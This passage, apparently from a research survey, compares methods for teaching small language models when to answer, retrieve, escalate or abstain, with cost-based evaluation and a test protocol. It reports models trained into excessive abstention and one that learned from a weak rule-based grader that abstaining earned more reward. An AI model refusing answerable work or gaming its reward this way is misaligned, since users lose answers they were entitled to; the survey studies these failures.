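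The selector won because it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 versus 0.779 for the original P(True). Terven and colleagues also tried using the 8,000 labels only to rescale the original P(True), which did no better than the filter. That fits Shen's proof that rescaling can't improve a ranking.

On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector still ranked answers fairly well there, with an AUROC of 0.787, but it was calibrated on TriviaQA, which made its confidence scores too high. At *t* = 0.85, 33.8% of its answers were wrong, and an error rate above 15% loses points. Recalibrating on a few hundred NQ-Open questions might have fixed this, but Terven and colleagues didn't try it.

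### Why reinforcement learning did less well here

All four variants scored far above the untrained model given the same kind of prompt. But on TriviaQA none matched the calibrated filter, which leaves the model unchanged and fits only two numbers. On NQ-Open, only variant C did better than the filter, and it still scored below zero. The changes between variants gave no consistent gain. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold had the largest average effect on TriviaQA, 3.6 points, but the effect ranged from +7.5 to −1.9 across the three seeds.

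The trained models hardly adjusted to the threshold they were given. When *t* rose from 0.65 to 0.85, variant C's coverage fell by 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for the selector. This is partly because the model learns from the differences in reward between replies to the same question. Suppose it answers a question four times and is right once. At *t* = 0.6, the right answer earns 0.4 and each wrong one earns −0.6. At *t* = 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. Every reward has dropped by 0.3, so the differences are unchanged and the model learns the same thing. The threshold matters only in groups of replies that mix answers with abstentions.

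The training was also small in scale. Each run used 504 questions, half the number first planned, on a single NVIDIA GB10 chip. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours in total, and the three selector runs took 1.9. Wei and colleagues used eight data-centre GPUs, updated all the model's weights and searched over training settings, while Mohamadi and colleagues had 80,000 puzzles. Terven and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning.

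Grading differed too. Terven and colleagues used exact matching, as Pandey did. In a review of 150 replies, 40 of the 62 that exact matching had marked wrong were right. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so the overall rate of such errors may be lower. Correcting those labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

The gap between these results and TruthRL's is smaller than it looks, because the two studies set different standards. On Natural Questions without documents, TruthRL's Llama 3.1 8B was right on 59% of the questions it answered, and its Qwen2.5-7B on 48%. Llama would score above zero at *t* = 0.5, but at 0.65 or 0.85 both models would score worse than a model that always abstained. On MuSiQue, both scored below zero even at 0.5, with or without documents. Selective answering on a new set of questions is therefore a problem for both methods.

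Terven and colleagues' closest evidence on small models comes from earlier runs with two 1.7-billion-parameter models, tested at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80. Reinforcement learning with a penalty produced scores of −0.4 and −3.4 points per 100 questions on TriviaQA. These were 13 and 34 points higher than the scores from training without a penalty, but no better than leaving every question unanswered. Nobody has yet tested their selector on a model of that size.

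### Teaching a model to act on its own belief

A model that ignores a stated threshold may estimate its chances of success reasonably well but fail to use the estimate. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with supervised examples. They trained three Gemma 4 models (5.1, 8 and 12 billion parameters) and three Qwen3.5 models (2, 4 and 9 billion).

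The decisions are about events in the world, such as whether a student will drop out, not about the model's own answers. The model first sees only the evidence and states a probability. The average probability from five such replies counts as its belief. Then, in a fresh conversation, it sees the same evidence with the costs, states a probability again and chooses an action. If unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, the model should intervene whenever it thinks the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

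This setup separates mistakes in choosing an action from mistakes in estimating a probability. Without training or a prompt to reason, a quarter to a half of each model's choices contradicted the probability it had stated in the same reply. Mentioning the costs also shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, even though the evidence was the same.

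For training, Yamin and colleagues paired each problem with the model's original belief and the action that follows from it. Some models learned to give a short answer, and others learned to write out the calculation. Both kinds became much more consistent, but what they learned transferred unevenly:

- **To new subjects**, the decision rule transferred well. With short answers, the error rate on five unseen subjects was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones for five models, and lower for the sixth.
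- **To new descriptions of the costs**, it transferred less well. If training left out a whole type of description, such as bets and trades, models giving short answers still contradicted themselves 16% to 43% of the time. Three of the models that wrote out the calculation did worse on such descriptions than they had before training with a prompt to reason.
- **Stable beliefs** showed the reverse pattern. New descriptions hardly disturbed them, but new subjects doubled or tripled the remaining shift.

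The models also learned to notice when a cost was missing. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and the model had to say what was missing and decline to choose. Before training, models giving short answers identified the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%.

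Learning this made the models worse at deciding when both costs were present. The best arrangement used two trained versions of the same model, one to check that the problem was complete and one to decide. For five of the six models, 88% to 99% of its final results were correct.

This training does not make the model's probability estimates accurate, because it never used the students' real outcomes. Suppose a student has a 5% chance of dropping out and the model estimates 30%. With the costs above, the model will intervene, at an expected cost of 95, when doing nothing would cost 50. That decision is perfect by the study's measures. A model that gave 30% for every student would also score perfectly. The fine-tuned escalation model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had the same weakness, since it could do the calculation but not estimate its own accuracy. A developer who trains a model this way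 still needs a reliable probability from another source, such as a calibrated selector.

### Models that learn to abstain too much

The main side effect of training a model to avoid errors is that it may decline questions it would have answered correctly. R-Tuning's accuracy figure doesn't measure this, because it covers only the questions the model answered.

Wei and colleagues report right answers as a share of all questions, which does show the loss. In their test of Qwen2.5-7B without documents, R-Tuning cost the model at least 57% of its right answers, and TruthRL at least 18%. (The true losses may be higher, since training can also produce new right answers.)

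R-Tuning did even worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training on CRAG's factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B declined 91.3% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. TruthRL's version declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Excessive caution explains only part of R-Tuning's drop in accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with no abstentions, cut accuracy to 16.3%, probably because the model learned to answer without working through the problem. A model that gets so few problems right should decline most of them. When Wei and colleagues instead fine-tuned on the model's own worked replies, including some that ended in "I don't know", accuracy was still 79.5%.

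Training can also make a model abstain too little, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with reasoning models. Abstention learned from examples can carry over poorly to new subjects, according to earlier work cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

Training with a poor grader can teach a model to abstain on nearly every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded replies with simple rules, the trained model answered only 3.6% of the questions, all wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Rules such as exact matching tend to reject some right answers, so the model probably learned that abstaining earned more reward than answering.

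Whether a model abstains too much also depends on *t*. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which make answering worthwhile above a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being right, respectively. They concluded that a reward of 0.5 leads to excessive abstention, but they compared all three models at *t* = 0.5. At *t* = 0.75, the most cautious model would do best, scoring 0.8 points per 100 questions, compared with −0.4 for the model trained with a reward of 0 and −5.8 for the one trained with −0.5.

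Mohamadi and colleagues checked for needless abstention by separating easy puzzles from hard ones. With penalties of 1 to 5, the models declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, even though the model trained without a penalty got only 10% to 20% of the hard ones wrong. The researchers also took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and gave it each puzzle repeatedly until it answered, up to 64 times. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About 15 of the 19 additional answers per 100 puzzles were therefore right, well above the 50% needed to justify answering at that penalty.

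Higher penalties made training unstable. With a penalty of 10, the model declined about 90% of the easy puzzles partway through training before settling at around 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. This was a training failure rather than a sensible response to the higher penalty, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 56 points per 100 puzzles under a penalty of 20.

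A score at a high threshold barely reflects this kind of failure. At *t* = 0.85, withholding a right answer loses only 0.15 points, so the filter that answered 2 of 2,000 questions in Terven and colleagues' test scored 0.8 points per 100 below the selector that answered 418. The difference is obvious in their separate coverage figures. A more direct check would be to measure the share of the original model's right answers that the new policy withholds, a version of Setiawan's false abstention cost.

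## Testing the four decisions together

The best action on a question depends on what the other actions would have achieved. A test of abstention treats a withheld wrong answer as a success, but abstaining was a mistake if a quick search would have found the right answer. Counting the right answers that a policy withholds doesn't reveal this mistake either.

Suppose a developer has 100 questions of four kinds and uses the penalties from the section on scoring: 1 for a wrong answer, 0.05 for a search, 0.12 for escalating and 0.30 for abstaining. The larger model that takes escalated questions can't see the user's files.

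| Kind of question | Number | Answer | Retrieve | Escalate | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact the small model knows | 40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Fact in the user's own files | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.30 |
| Hard reasoning | 20 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| No possible answer | 20 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.30 |
| Total cost | 100 | 60 | 45 | 52 | 30 |

Choosing the lowest-cost action for each question would give a total cost of 9.4. If a confidence signal detects all 60 of the small model's errors and raises no false alarms, a policy that abstains on those 60 questions has a total cost of 18. A policy that escalates them has a total cost of 47.2, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Both policies use the same signal, so both would get a perfect score on a test of error detection.

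*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty for declining is accurate only if whoever takes over has the same expected loss on every question. Otherwise, only the output of the whole system counts. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) applies a similar idea to retrieval. Its controller abstains only when confidence is low, the evidence is insufficient and another search is unlikely to help.

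### Running every action on every question

The table above is a miniature version of the full test. The developer runs every action on every question and records whether the result was right and what it cost. The policy then picks one action per question, and its total cost, *P*, follows from the table. Two other totals put *P* in context: *F*, the cost of the best fixed action, and *H*, the cost of the best action for each question in hindsight. The policy's share of the possible improvement is

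(*F* − *P*) / (*F* − *H*).

In the example, the policy that abstains on every error scores (30 − 18) / (30 − 9.4), or 58%, and the one that escalates every error scores −83%. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) uses a similar scale for clarifying questions, but compares each policy with a reference planner and with the best policy that answers immediately.

Each combination of actions, such as searching and then abstaining if nothing useful turns up, needs its own column. The developer also has to make the model answer the questions that the policy would decline, because there is no other way to tell whether abstaining withheld a correct answer.

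Sometimes the full test shows that a system gains nothing by choosing between actions. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that had to choose between reciting an updated fact, reasoning over retrieved evidence and abstaining. After trying to improve the part that made this choice, its developers ran every action on 1,689 questions. They found that a one-line fixed rule succeeded on 78.74% of them, as often as choosing the best action in hindsight. Abstaining was never the only action that worked, so these benchmarks can't show whether a system abstains well.

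When *H* is much lower than *F*, part of the gap may be luck. Suppose answering, retrieving and escalating each have an independent 50% chance of being right on every question. At least one will be right 87.5% of the time on average, but no policy can be expected to be right more than half the time. *Adaptive Policy-Guided Error Mitigation (APGEM)* (2026), a paper on quantum machine learning, avoids this problem by running each action repeatedly and treating the one with the best average as the ideal choice.

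Even without luck, hindsight uses information that the policy didn't have. *Gather or Act?* (2026) studies operators who must respond to faults in industrial systems before they know the cause. A policy that knew the true cause still lost 0.83 and 1.49 cost points per decision on two test sets when judged by what the operators could have known. When the evidence was ambiguous, the best choice was often to gather more. *H* is therefore a limit on what a policy could achieve, and a reasonable target may be well short of it.

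### Choosing how complex the policy should be

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, used the full design with the same four actions. They asked how complex a policy, or controller, the available data can support, and compared four classes:

- **Fixed action:** the system does the same thing on every question.
- **Group rule:** the system sorts questions into a few groups and has one action for each.
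- **Per-question rule:** a trained classifier picks an action from the confidence scores and other features of each question.
- **Outside signal:** the system follows a separate source of information when that source is confident, and otherwise uses one of the simpler rules.

Each class includes the simpler ones as special cases, so a more complex class could never do worse given unlimited data. It can do worse when fitted to only a few hundred questions, because it has more to estimate from the same data and may fit noise.

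Their sample-size formula covers a simple per-question rule that answers when confidence is high and uses a fallback, such as abstaining, for the least confident share *q* of questions. The fallback pays only if enough of those questions would otherwise have got wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.30, the break-even share is 30%. The number of questions needed is about

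*n* = 2α(1 − α) ln(2/δ) / (*q*β²).

Here α is the signal's AUROC, β is the margin by which α exceeds the break-even share, and δ is the accepted chance that the test gives the wrong result on whether the rule helps. With α = 0.75, *q* = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.10 needs about 461 questions and a margin of 0.05 needs about 1,845. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. The formula is somewhat conservative, since 43% to 69% of the number it gives was enough in a simulation.

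A larger problem is that the formula uses AUROC in place of the share of wrong answers in the fallback group, and the two can be very different. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures, the model got 17% wrong. Even if all its errors were among the least confident 30% of questions, they would make up only 56% of that group, below the break-even share of 63%, so abstaining on the whole group would raise the loss. Yet the formula gives a comfortable margin of 0.25 and a minimum of 45 questions, because the AUROC was 0.87. A developer should measure the share of wrong answers in the fallback group directly.

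### What the four benchmarks showed

The loss in these tests is 1 for a wrong answer, plus up to 1 for an unsupported or contradicted claim, plus a small charge for computation. Abstaining always has a loss of 1. The table gives the best average loss in each class:

| Benchmark | Questions | Fixed action | Group rule | Per-question rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-Spam, text messages | 1,114 | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 |
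| HallusionBench, misleading images | 920 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.897 |
| A-OKVQA, questions about pictures | 1,145 | 0.414 | 0.390 | 0.381 |
| FOLIO, logical deductions | 203 | 0.752 | 0.720 | 0.755 |

On SMS-Spam, another action was better than answering directly for only 0.9% of the messages, so no policy could gain much. Adaptive policies helped on HallusionBench and A-OKVQA, but the group and per-question rules differed by only about 0.01. Another group rule, based on a shallow decision tree, reached 0.374 on A-OKVQA and beat the per-question rule. On HallusionBench, changing the weights in the loss reversed the order in two of seven versions.

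FOLIO is the case where the coarse group rule beat the per-question rule. By the formula, the per-question rule needed 1,898 questions, but it had only 203. It did slightly worse than always answering directly, while the group rule lowered the loss by 0.033, equivalent to withholding 12 wrong answers across the 203 questions. The result also depends on how the groups are formed, because the decision tree that did well on A-OKVQA scored 0.798 on FOLIO, worse than every class in the table. When Jiang and colleagues chose the rule automatically from the training questions alone, the gain shrank to 0.003. FOLIO is therefore weak evidence for preferring simple rules when data are scarce, though the advice is sensible.

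The experiment used two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, except on SMS-Spam, which used ordinary text classifiers. The 3-billion-parameter version answered directly and carried out the "retrieve" action, and the 7-billion version received escalated questions. To "retrieve", the model described the picture or listed the facts in the text, then answered again, without consulting any documents. The 7-billion version was only 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one on the two picture benchmarks and slightly less accurate on FOLIO. On HallusionBench, abstaining was the best fixed action, and the best policy with four groups was to answer in one and abstain in the other three. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about choosing between answering and abstaining than about choosing among all four actions.

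The per-question rules also used information that a deployed system wouldn't have in time. They took as input the answers from all three non-abstaining actions and, on the picture benchmarks, ten sampled answers. A controller that uses the larger model's answer to decide whether to escalate has already called that model and revealed the prompt, but the loss penalizes only the action it finally picks.

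The fourth class did best on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, with a loss of 0.821 against 0.845 for the best simpler rule. The outside signal came from software that reads the text in the pictures. However, both question-answering methods were very weak, with accuracies of 8.4% and 15.4% when used alone.

### Trivial policies that look careful

A policy that always takes the same action can get a perfect score on a narrow measure. Nguy (2026), in *Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?*, tested a system that compared an agent's proposed actions with written rules and had to choose "act", "hold" or "escalate". It escalated all 2,304 actions, so it caught all 840 that needed escalation and never permitted a forbidden one.

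It also mishandled 1,464 actions by escalating them, 672 that it should have allowed and 792 that it should have stopped. Its accuracy was 36.5%, the same as always escalating would have scored, compared with 34.4% for always holding and 29.2% for always acting. The system therefore showed no ability to tell the cases apart. It used numerical representations of text and a simple classifier rather than a generative model, but a small language model with a very strict threshold could behave the same way.

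Reporting how often the policy chose each action would reveal this immediately. The random baseline used for cascades also extends to all four actions. If the real policy escalates 30% of questions and abstains on 10%, the random policy escalates and abstains at the same rates.

### Changing one fact

Another way to keep trivial policies from scoring well is to write questions in pairs, with one change that reverses the right decision. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 such pairs for agents that use software tools. In one task, the agent must confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing. In the version where the agent should stop, the file's own data give the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025.

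An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* passes with probability *p*(1 − *p*), at most 25%. The two versions share nearly all their wording, so pairs also limit the word-counting shortcut that Wagner found in SelfAware.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline. If the two abilities were unrelated, the expected pass rate would be about 0.806 × 0.591 = 47.6%, close to the actual average. How well a model does tasks seems to be a poor predictor of whether it will notice when it should stop. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4% of pairs, almost the same as Gemini, but it was better at declining (79.0% against 65.4%)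 and worse at acting (76.5% against 90.5%).

None of the 17 was a small open model, and results for small models could be worse or just different. The test counts either a refusal or a clarifying question as abstaining, so it can't show whether an agent chose well between them.

The same method could cover all four decisions. One pair of test cases can ask about a dog's dose with and without the dog's weight, which changes the right action from answering to asking the owner. A second pair can move the necessary fact from the prompt into a searchable file, so that the model should retrieve it. A third can keep the question identical and switch off the connection to the larger model, so the small model can no longer escalate to it.

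Researchers can also vary the amount of evidence a model sees. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) presents 50 clinical cases with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence. When a Qwen model could only decide or abstain, it decided in 42% of cases with a quarter of the evidence and 88% with all of it. These rates show that the model responded to the amount of evidence, but they don't measure whether its decisions were right.

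### Finding the part that failed

When a policy picks a bad action, a developer needs to know what to repair. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) divides the system into a signal (such as the chance that the evidence is sufficient), a rule that turns the signal into an action, and the execution of that action. Recording each part separately shows where a failure began.

Sun tested this with a scheduling assistant that had to create a meeting or ask for missing details. With Llama 3 8B, the system succeeded in every run when two details were missing, but in only 75% of runs when one was missing. In the main failures, the signal correctly identified the meeting's length as the missing detail, and the rule correctly triggered a question. But the model then asked for the start time, which the user had already given. Restricting the question to the missing detail raised success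 to 100%, with no change to the signal or the rule. If the test had recorded only final success, a developer could have adjusted the threshold even though it was working.

In a retrieval test with IBM's Granite 4 Micro, the failures came from the rule. The model had to decide whether to fetch more passages or stop. On 50 questions where the answer appeared only after further searching, a single prompt that left the choice to the model succeeded about 12% of the time. In 64% of the failures, the model stated that the answer was missing and stopped anyway. When the same model instead estimated the chance that the passages were sufficient, and outside code applied a threshold, success rose to about 86%. (A table in the paper gives 14% and 88%.)

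This comparison leaves out the best fixed action, which is to always search twice. Success required only that the answer appear somewhere in the final passages. The two permitted extra searches could reach all 50 answers, so always searching twice would have scored 100%. The threshold's real benefit was saving searches. It used an average of 1.2 extra searches per question across all 150 test questions, instead of 2.

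A developer can also locate a fault by replacing one part with a perfect version. Setiawan gave the passage check a correct answer to compare with, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated the model's accuracy in the prompt. Nguy gave the system every written rule instead of the few its search had selected. No decisions changed, so the fault lay in how the system interpreted the rules rather than in finding them.

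### Whether text can reveal what a model knows

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that someone who sees only a model's text can't reliably tell an honest answer from a plausible invention. If they are right, this limits what any text-based test can show.

The first proof uses a question about what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. If the study exists, the model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should abstain. A model that sees only the question must behave identically in both cases. It can't give the right answer more than half the time and also abstain more than half the time, so in at least one case it must respond correctly no more than half the time.

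The second proof allows the model to read documents, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. But if the supervisor who rewards the model lacks the resources to check an invented conclusion, the same text earns the same reward in both worlds, and training can't teach the model when to produce that text.

Both proofs follow from their assumptions, but the assumptions are strong. The first proof defines honesty as giving the right answer whenever one exists. A model that says "I don't know" about a real study it has never read would count as dishonest, although most people would call that reply honest. The proof therefore shows that no model can know every fact from the question alone. It also assumes the model is the same in both worlds, but a model trained in the world where the study exists might have read it and so have different weights.

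The second proof considers one uncheckable answer in isolation. In practice, a model can learn from questions the supervisor can check and apply what it learned to other questions. Wei and colleagues trained on questions with known answers, and this also reduced errors on question sets they hadn't used in training. Mason and Anand themselves limit their claim to checking answers during deployment and exclude retraining.

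Their measurements also show that the text of an answer gives some indication of whether it is wrong. They tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 ordinary factual questions and 100 designed to provoke made-up answers. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so it tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Someone who knew this could reverse the score and get an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. The best text features reached 0.70, and token entropy reached 0.757. The reversal may be specific to these questions, since Shen and Cacioli found no clear reversal on more ordinary ones.

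Token entropy still helped to choose which answers to check. Without checks, the models handled 75.8% of the questions correctly. Checking the most suspect 30% of answers raised this to 87.6% when they were ranked by length and 90.2% when ranked by entropy. Checking a random 30% would give about 83% if every wrong answer checked was corrected. Entropy is an imperfect guide because the models invented citations with high confidence, and an honest "I don't know" can have entropy as low as that of a confident answer.

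The text-only assumption usually doesn't hold for a small model on local hardware, because the developer can read token probabilities and often hidden states. A developer who has only text can still ask the question again in another way, as Second Guess does. A tester also has the right answers, which Mason and Anand's supervisor lacks. Running every action shows whether the model could have answered a question it declined. The argument still supports a warning that, in deployment, a single fluent answer that nobody can check is weak evidence of the model's knowledge.

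### A short test protocol

In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) offer a 14-item checklist for evaluating models like Jev, which Wu and Lim used to control agents. They based it on 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 12 gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. Five used a confidence threshold to pass decisions to another model, but only one of these compared the result with a cheap cascade of ordinary language models. They also found a case where escalation could correct few errors, because the larger models repeated Jev's answer in 96% of their verdicts on its most confident errors.

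Most of the checklist applies equally well to small language models. Combined with the studies above, it suggests this procedure:

1. List the available actions and set their costs before running anything, including the cost of exposing a private prompt. Repeat the comparison with a few other plausible costs to see whether the winner changes.
2. Collect questions for which each action is sometimes the best one, and include pairs in which one changed fact reverses the decision. Shuffle multiple-choice options, since the right one always came first in a version of TruthfulQA, and check whether word counts alone predict the right action.
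3. Run every action on every question with the compressed model that users will have. Record correctness, cost and delay, along with the exact model version and the date. Repeat the runs if the outputs vary.
4. Compare the best fixed action with the best choice in hindsight. If they cost nearly the same, use the fixed action and stop there.
5. Set thresholds on one part of the data, freeze them, and test on the rest. Then test on a second dataset, where Terven and colleagues' selector did worse than always abstaining. Give the policy only the information it would have at that point in real use.
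6. Compare the policy with every fixed action, a random policy with the same action rates and a single confidence threshold. If it escalates, add a cheap cascade of ordinary models.
7. Report the difference in cost with a confidence interval, calculated from the same questions for both policies, and show how often the policy chose each action. A few hundred questions may be enough to detect a large gain, but a small one can take thousands.
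8. Take the most expensive mistakes and replace the signal with the correct value. If the action is still wrong, repair the rule. If the action is right but the result is wrong, repair the execution.
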